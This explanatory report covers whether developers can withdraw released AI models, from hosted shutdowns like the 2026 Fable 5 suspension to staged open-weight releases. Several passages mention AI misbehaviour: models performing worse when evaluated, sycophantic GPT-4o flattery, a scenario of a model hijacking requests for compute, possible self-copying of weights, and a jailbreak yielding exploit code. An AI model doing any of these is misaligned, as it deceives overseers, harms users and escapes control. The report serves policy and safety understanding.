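# Can AI developers revoke or restrict access to a released model once it proves dangerous?

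## What does it mean to take back a released model?

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. The model may later prove dangerous, for example by helping with cyberattacks or weapons work in ways that nobody noticed during testing, or by giving advice that harms the people who follow it. Whether the developer can then take it back depends mainly on where the model runs. The developer can stop a model that runs only on its own computers. Once people have downloaded the model, however, each of them has a working copy, and the developer can only make requests, threaten legal action and use whatever influence it has over the websites that distribute the file.

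### Weights, hosting and downloads

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous numbers of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are a very long list of numbers that can be stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

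The hardware needed to run a released model can be expensive. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end graphics chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. But people can rent such chips from cloud companies, and some smaller models run on a personal computer. Hardware prices therefore limit how many people can use a large model, but they don't let the developer choose who those people are.

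With hosted access, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and nobody else receives the weights. People send it requests through an app, and other software sends them through a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. People often call such models "open source", though most of these releases leave out the training code and data. Other companies can also host an open-weight model and sell access to it. To the customer, this looks just like the developer's own service, but the developer has no direct way to turn it off.

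Weights usually come with a license, which gives legal permission to use them on certain terms. Standard software licenses such as MIT and Apache deal mainly with copying and redistribution, but some AI developers also forbid certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such bans are easy to enforce, and point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's license prohibited it. A license can give the developer grounds to sue, but it doesn't disable copies of the weights that people already have.

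People who download weights also change them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if its makers start from the other model's weights and then adapt them. There are several common ways to make a derivative model:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
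- An adapter is a small trainable add-on to a base model whose own weights stay fixed.
- Merging combines the weights of several models.

One release can have many descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. Merging complicates the lineage further because a merged model has more than one parent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) lists both a Google model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models among the parents of an NVIDIA model.

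In distillation, someone trains a new model on the outputs of an old one without copying its weights, so the result is not a derivative model in this sense. Distillation also works on hosted models, so others can reproduce some of a model's abilities even if they never obtain its weights. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones.

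### Permission, availability and use

Talk of "revoking" a model runs together three things that a developer might want to end.

Taking back a released model can mean withdrawing permission to use it. In a revocation, the developer chooses to end the license even though the user has not broken its terms. In a termination for breach, the license ends because the user broke a term. Either way, a person who has downloaded the model can still run it after losing the right to do so.

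Withdrawal ends a model's availability, meaning that nobody supplies it to new users any longer. A takedown is narrower because it only means that a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, removes the model's files or page. Existing copies keep working, and their holders may be doing nothing wrong, since the license may well remain in force. Microsoft's WizardLM-2, for example, stayed in circulation after its removal.

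Ending use is the hardest of the three, because it requires the people who already have the model to stop running it. A withdrawal that goes this far is called a recall.

For a hosted model, it hardly matters whether the developer sets out to end the model's availability, its use or the customer's permission to use it. When the developer turns off the service, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, availability and use end together, regardless of the customer's contract. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can end any one of the three without ending the other two.

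The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Under *Article 3*, withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to have a system already supplied to deployers returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

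The EU AI Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal fit downloaded weights badly. Both are based on what a measure aims to do, so a provider could carry out a recall, as defined, while thousands of copies kept running. Both also apply to an "AI system", whereas the Act treats a general-purpose AI model as something separate that a system may contain. Recall covers systems made available to deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist running a downloaded model on a home computer seems to fall outside the definition.

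### The range of release

Release is not a choice between a locked vault and a public download. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can touch to releases that include weights, data and code without restrictions on use. For the question of taking a model back, the levels that matter are these:

| Level of release | What outsiders receive | What the developer still controls |
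|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Hosted app | Answers | Accounts, filters, usage records, the version of the model, the off switch |
| Hosted programming interface | Answers that other software can request | Accounts, filters, usage records, the version, the off switch, but not what customers have already built from the answers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customized version that stays on the developer's computers | Accounts, the training examples it accepts, the off switch for the customized version |
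| Gated download | A copy of the weights, after an identity check or acceptance of terms | Who gets the next copy from the developer, the license terms, a list of the first recipients |
| Unrestricted download | A copy of the weights | Its own download page and the license terms |

Adding the training data and code to a download changes little here, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

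Developers lose the most control over a model between hosted fine-tuning and gated download. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) puts the boundary at the point where weights become publicly downloadable. Zhang argues that after this point, a developer can no longer update safety filters, cut off access, monitor use or shut the whole system down.

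Gated download is an intermediate case. A file sent to forty vetted laboratories is as easy to copy as one on a public page, so the developer technically loses control with the first transfer. But the developer knows which laboratories received the file, has terms with each of them, and can ask them to delete it. This may help a good deal if all forty are careful, but it helps very little once a copy has leaked.

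Hosting has weak points too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use a hosted fine-tuning service to override a model's safety training. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer would have no more control over that copy than over a downloaded model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

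A developer can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, but once it has published the weights, it can limit only later versions of the model to hosted access.

### Why danger surfaces after release

All this would matter less if developers could find the danger before release. A leading developer may spend weeks testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking. However, Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

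Some of the gap comes from the tests themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe multiple-choice tests that models can pass by using shortcuts, and experiments in which models performed worse when evaluated than in other settings. They also report a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable versions.

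After release, a model has far more users than it had testers, and they try things that nobody on the test team thought of. For instance, researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Users also find ways to get better work out of a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a little fine-tuning or repeated rounds of reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what was advertised, and that nobody understands this untapped ability well in open-weight models.

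Modification widens the gap further, because the model in use may differ from the one the developer tested. Tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards or add dangerous skills by altering its weights, is still low. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defenses withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by outside teams, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken safeguards. Developers can test how well a model resists deliberate tampering by attacking it themselves before release, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

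Tools can give a model new abilities without changing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment on a model whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of its training data. The model could still answer questions on the subject once the researchers gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper. A search tool can supply such documents automatically. So a finding that a model is safe applies only to the model combined with the tools that existed at the time, and those tools keep improving.

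Open release can either speed up or delay the discovery of a model's dangers. Outside researchers can examine downloaded weights far more thoroughly than a hosted service, which helps them find flaws. But the developer no longer sees what anyone does with the model, so it loses the usage records that would show a pattern of abuse, and it may well learn of the problem from the news.

### Four tests for any measure

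Developers, platforms and governments have tried or proposed many ways of taking a model back, from license clauses to hardware locks. We can compare them by asking four questions.

1. How fast does the measure work? When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI put the previous version back. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face by Casper and colleagues' count. That is roughly 100,000 a day. Not every download is a new user, but a week spent deciding whether to act could still mean several hundred thousand more copies.

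2. How many copies does it reach? The developer's own page is only the start. There are also re-uploads on other sites, copies on private drives, the servers of companies that host the model commercially, and the derivatives. If IBM took down the Granite 3.1 base model, its 146 descendants would not disappear with it.

3. Does it bind people who do not want to comply? This is probably the most important question where the fear is deliberate misuse, since the people who cause the worry are the least likely to delete a file on request. A measure can fail here and still be worth taking. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from hosting platforms a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), likewise thinks that halting downloads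 slows the spread of a model that nobody can roll back.

4. Can anyone detect non-compliance? A hosting company can check its own records for a customer who has opened a second account. On public platforms, outsiders can at least compare licenses, and Laufer and colleagues found derivatives whose licenses depart from the terms of the model they came from. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry from its weights, or hide an identifying mark in them before release. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both techniques with some effort, and both need a model to examine. Someone who runs a copy offline and never publishes it gives them nothing to work with.

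## Can a developer switch off a model that it hosts?

A developer can switch off a model that it hosts within hours. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off every user of its two newest models about five hours after receiving a government order. Deciding to do this without an order is harder, and a shutdown takes away a tool that customers may have built their work around.

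### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5 to all its customers the same day (AWS, 2026).

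On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called the White House. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit one.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model,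 and that Amodei refused.

The Commerce Department's order, which arrived at 5:21 pm, used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that officials had not specified their security concern and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak.

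The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Anthropic also sells its models through cloud companies, so it had to cut off those customers too. It asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. Amazon posted a notice of the request at 9:26 pm Eastern, according to the log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The model also disappeared from Microsoft's cloud and from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and sessions in progress began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

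The models came back in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of US organizations, numbering over 100 according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick's letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), based the decision on the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the technology would reach people who should not have it, and on his conclusion that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that Lutnick did not explain.

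On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls altogether, again citing an evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That day Anthropic publicly committed to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's products on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. The company said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

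### Speed, reach and the decision to act

The shutdown worked about as well as anyone could expect. It cut off access worldwide in an evening, and it didn't require users' cooperation because none of them had a copy of the weights. It was also reversible, which matters when the evidence is in dispute, as it was here. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Customers got the product back after some weeks, so if the government was wrong, their loss was temporary.

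A developer can only sort users by what it knows about them. Anthropic could distinguish between accounts but not between citizens and foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone, although the order covered only some users. When Mythos 5 partly returned, Lutnick's list of named organizations avoided much of this problem.

The episode is much weaker evidence about what a developer would do without an order. Anthropic could have switched Fable 5 off at the first call on Friday. Officials say it declined, and Anthropic says it thought the jailbreak was minor. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, but carrying out the order took at most the last five hours. Anthropic could also point to the order when customers complained. A company that withdraws a product on its own judgment has to defend that judgment, and Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing earlier the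 same month, as Kahn noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

### Measures short of shutdown

Developers can also restrict a model without switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave the first systematic account of such restrictions. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use, after finding a danger that earlier tests missed. The paper covers only models whose developer, or another company upstream of the user, still controls access. It calls such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released models.

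O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures into five kinds. The examples in the last column include later events and one of their own scenarios.

| Kind of measure | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Bans accounts or groups, or admits only approved ones | Mythos 5 returning to listed organizations |
| Limit frequency | Caps requests, users or applications | In a scenario, an hourly cap after agents run a political destabilization campaign |
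| Limit features | Filters answers, shortens the text a model can handle at once, ends customer fine-tuning | A new filter on Fable 5 |
| Restrict uses | Forbids high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing | A ban on use in self-driving cars |
| Shut down | Pulls the model from the market, cuts the power or destroys the files | The June 2026 suspension |

Developers can combine these measures, for example by keeping a powerful model running for hospitals and outside auditors while moving everyone else back to an older version. Banning individual accounts is the least disruptive option, but it works only if the developer can identify the person behind the account, which is hardest when that person reaches the model through another company's app.

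Anthropic filters conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. While Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior in Amazon's report, and then brought the model back. The company says this classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. The repair took far longer than the shutdown, which suggests that a developer facing an urgent danger may have to shut the model down first and build a filter afterwards.

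A developer can also restrict a hosted model without its users noticing. At launch, Anthropic limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models, and it did not plan to tell users when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the policy. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison reported the next day in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). No government had ordered either change. Control over a hosted model is useful in an emergency, but customers have to trust the developer not to abuse it.

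O'Brien and colleagues spend most of their paper on the organization behind these measures. They borrow a four-stage routine from cybersecurity:

1. In preparation, the company decides which events should trigger a restriction and who may order one.
2. In monitoring, staff and automated tools look for those events in usage records, repeated tests, user complaints and the news.
3. In execution, the company contains the damage, warns officials and other developers, and moves critical customers to a backup.
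4. In recovery, it repairs the model, tests the repair, decides whether to restore service and works out why nobody caught the problem earlier.

How quickly a developer can shut down a model depends partly on who may order it. In a scenario described by O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 am to get itself more computing power. An automatic limit suspends the service for all but a few essential customers once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. By 5 am, the security team works out that something is badly wrong. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader orders a full shutdown, as the company's written plan allows. Without such a plan, the model would have kept running until somebody senior woke up. The paper compares the team leader's authority to the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop the line.

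Monitoring can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this policy had real drawbacks for its relationship with them. A developer that stores no customer data protects privacy better but is less likely to notice a pattern of misuse.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI took back an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, by its own decision. The updated model was sycophantic: besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

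- On Thursday, April 24, the company began rolling out the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear to them that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior.
- On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours.

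OpenAI restored the old version of ChatGPT's model for free users first and planned to restore it for paying users later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The rollback took longer than the Fable 5 shutdown because OpenAI was replacing a model while people kept using ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company says it moved gradually to keep the service stable. As a result, nobody lost access to ChatGPT. The quick change to the system prompt also gave users some improvement in less than a day.

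Most of the delay came before the rollback began. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it. It later called this the wrong decision. After launch, the company took two more days to be sure enough to act. A developer with full control of a model can still be slow to recognize a danger, particularly one that users enjoy.

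Rolling back also requires an earlier version that is safe. OpenAI had one because the update had introduced the problem. If the danger lies in the underlying model, older versions may share it. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the hijacked requests, the company also keeps its earlier models offline until it has checked them for the same behavior.

### The cost to customers

Sudden shutdowns hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. In an open letter described by BitsMinds, 76 cybersecurity specialists argued that the order took away defenders' best tool without slowing attackers. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that requests to Fable 5 were failing the morning after the shutdown at Netlify, a company whose gateway connects customers' software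 to AI models.

Yet this was probably an easy case, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's previous best model was still available. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft pulled after 16 hours, and Galactica, a science model that Meta pulled after three days, before many other products depended on either. They expect companies to become less willing to act as more products come to rely on their models. They warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives, so not all of a developer's reasons for hesitating might be bad.

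Their remedy is to arrange backups in advance. Depending on the customer, the backup could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. After the Fable 5 episode, *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order*, from the law firm Steptoe, similarly advised readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model. A backup from the same developer is convenient but may fail at the same time if the danger affects the whole family of models.

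Developers also lose revenue during the outage, and may lose customers to less cautious competitors that keep their models available. This gives every developer a reason to delay withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest mutual insurance clubs like those in shipping, where companies pool large losses. A club for AI developers could compensate a member that had to withdraw a model, with rules to stop members from abusing it.

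### Contracts and cloud partners

Contracts can make developers more hesitant to restrict a model. Service agreements often promise that a product will be available for a minimum share of the time, or that the supplier will fix faults by a deadline. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write exceptions into these agreements, so that they don't face pressure to restore a dangerous model early, and to make clear before launch that they may restrict the model.

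Fable 5 shows how long customers expect a model to remain available by default. AWS's documentation page, *Claude Fable 5*, listed an end-of-life date no sooner than June 9, 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months. The government order superseded that schedule after three days. To withdraw the model voluntarily, Anthropic would have had to rely on whatever exceptions its contracts contained.

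A developer may also need a cloud partner's cooperation to end access if the partner runs the model or has its weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to require such partners to carry out the developer's decisions. Amazon did so promptly in June 2026, but it had raised the alarm itself, and a federal order was behind the request. A partner that was earning a lot from a model and was unconvinced that it was dangerous might well take longer.

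### Stolen weights and collected answers

Switching off a hosted service does nothing to a stolen copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues also raise the more speculative possibility that a model could copy its own weights to other computers without permission. They see cloud companies as a partial defense. These companies own the data centers where most large AI deployments run, so they could look for a dangerous model among their customers and cut it off. They would not catch a thief who runs a single copy on private hardware.

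The developer also cannot take back answers the model has already given. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen and shared it widely, closing the user's account prevents further requests but doesn't contain the design. This is why O'Brien and colleagues want some filters to act automatically, before an answer leaves the developer's computers.

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, is just as hard to undo. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but the company has acknowledged that some actors are willing to violate those terms. A thousand examples can be enough for distillation, so Fable 5's first three days on sale would have been ample time to collect them. Switching Fable 5 off would have stopped the supply of new examples, but any model already trained on its answers would have kept working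 on its owner's computers.

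## Does releasing a model in stages keep withdrawal possible?

Staged access means releasing a model to successively wider groups, with a decision before each step. While the model stays on computers the developer controls, the developer can reverse any of these decisions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It cannot undo publishing the weights, so staging keeps withdrawal possible only until that step. Whether delaying publication helps depends on what the developer learns in the meantime and whether it is prepared to cancel. So far, developers of open-weight models have mostly waited days or weeks and then published.

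### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. Two larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November, after OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers had published a replica of the full model.

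Each of these stages put weights on the internet permanently. If the small version had turned out to be harmful in March, OpenAI could not have taken it back and could only have declined to publish the larger ones.

Later developers mostly staged access to a single model instead. From 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service, at first to people on a waiting list. In 2022 the governance researcher Toby Shevlane called this approach "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through an interface that limits what they can do with it. The developer can tighten or loosen the limits as it learns more. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described the levels between closed and open release as a gradient. A developer can move back and forth among the hosted levels.

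### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Most partners made or maintained widely used software, and they were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. In June Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 remained limited to trusted partners.

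Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so no step in this sequence was irreversible. The June suspension showed that the company could still cut off both the wide group and the narrow one. Anthropic used staging here to control who had the strongest version and when, not to keep withdrawal possible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the approach of the Chinese developer Z.ai, which limited access only temporarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, and the requirement has no end date.

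### Short holds at Moonshot and Z.ai

Developers that intend to publish weights have begun to host the model first. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service about ten days before it released the weights. Whatever the reason for the gap, Moonshot could still have decided during that time not to release them.

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying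 the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.ai had partly caused the problem by training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, letting it practice in controlled environments. But in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this later phase of training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on a test called ExploitBench, up from the previous model's 24.4.

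During the hold, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The refusal training is part of the weights, but the screening and monitoring run on a server, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

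Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on August 28, on schedule. The license requires a safety review only for organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. By September 6, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads and 37 quantized versions. If the partners had found something alarming the next day, Z.ai would have been no more able to withdraw the model than a developer that had released it without waiting.

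Z.ai first offered a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, as an anonymous hosted model called Ox Alpha. It was available on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, and on other platforms. The model became popular before Z.ai confirmed it was the developer and released the weights. An anonymous trial can show a developer how people use a model, but users who find a danger don't know whom to tell.

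Z.ai has split the release of its next model, GLM-5.4, into more steps. On November 23 it opened the model to subscribers of its coding plan and on several coding platforms. The API was to follow after a safety assessment, and the weights later, "in a responsible way", with no date given, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The API opened on December 2, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Leaving the date open is an improvement on the two-week hold, because a developer that has announced a publication date can't act on bad news without breaking a promise.

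### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a policy that says when it will not release weights. The company remains committed to open weights in general, but it now requires separate approvals for hosted service and open-weight release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model with middling overall scores could still be dangerous in one of these areas. The fullest account of the resulting tiers comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, another Chinese-language report:

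| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or stronger than that model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
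| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, recorded internally; committee approval is also needed |

A red line is a level of danger the company treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where someone deploys the model, who the attacker is, and what the model enables them to do. The safety margin is the distance between the model's remaining risk and the red line.

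Two parts of DeepSeek's policy address the fact that publication is final. For L2 models, the company prioritizes mitigations that keep working after release, which rules out relying on server-side filters. The tests without guardrails examine the model roughly as a downloader would receive it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The measures after publication are much weaker. The company will follow news and research about its models and take reports from the public.

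The safety margin is hard to check from outside because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment, sets no fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis for top-tier models. The model card will summarize the test results and the reasons for release. The ethics committee that approves releases has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management and teams, including safety, legal, product and operations, and it may invite outside experts.

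A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released. If a competitor publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's held-back L2 model becomes L1 without any change to its weights, and the company can then publish it under standard procedures. A reasonable argument for this is that a model weaker than one already in circulation adds little new danger. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least cautious one would set the limit for all of them. DeepSeek's policy also requires it to estimate a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which might limit this effect.

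It isn't clear that the policy is still in force. The document was gone from DeepSeek's website on December 4, a day after publication, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies saved by social media users. The outlet gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the document, or it may have changed its mind about it.

### Has staging led anyone to withhold weights for good?

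None of these cases has yet ended with a developer deciding never to publish. OpenAI released all of GPT-2, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3. GLM-5.4 is still pending, and DeepSeek's policy is too new to have stopped a release. Anthropic has kept the weights of Mythos, but it never planned to release them.

One of Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023 may be the closest example of a permanent refusal to release. Meta published three sizes and delayed a fourth, with 34 billion weights, because it had not had enough time to test that model for misuse. Meta never released it in its original form, but a month after publishing the other three, it published a programming model of the same size built from Llama 2.

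This record could mean that the models that reached the last step were all safe enough to publish, that the holds were too short to reveal much, or that the companies had already decided to release them. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart more easily if developers stated beforehand which findings would stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of developers' published safety policies, found that every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

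Developers can also weaken a model before publishing it. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to lower the risk of publishing the weights, 观察者网 reports. Developers will probably respond to a bad test result this way more often than by withholding the model permanently, since they can still release it. The value of weakening a model depends on how hard it is to train the lost ability back in.

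### How much can a hosted stage discover?

An example with invented numbers illustrates what waiting can achieve. Suppose that some models have a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed, and that each month of hosted use has a 30% chance of revealing it. The chance that the ability stays hidden for three months is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so three months of hosting would reveal it in about 66% of these models.

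Now take 1,000 models. A hundred are dangerous, and hosted use exposes 66 of them. The other 34 pass, together with the 900 harmless ones. A model that has passed therefore has a 34 in 934 chance of being dangerous, or 3.7%. In general, after *t* months the remaining chance is

0.1 × 0.7^*t* ÷ (0.1 × 0.7^*t* + 0.9).

| Hosted use before the weights come out | Dangerous models found | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
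|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| 10 days | 11% | 9.0% |
| 2 weeks | 15% | 8.6% |
| 3 months | 66% | 3.7% |
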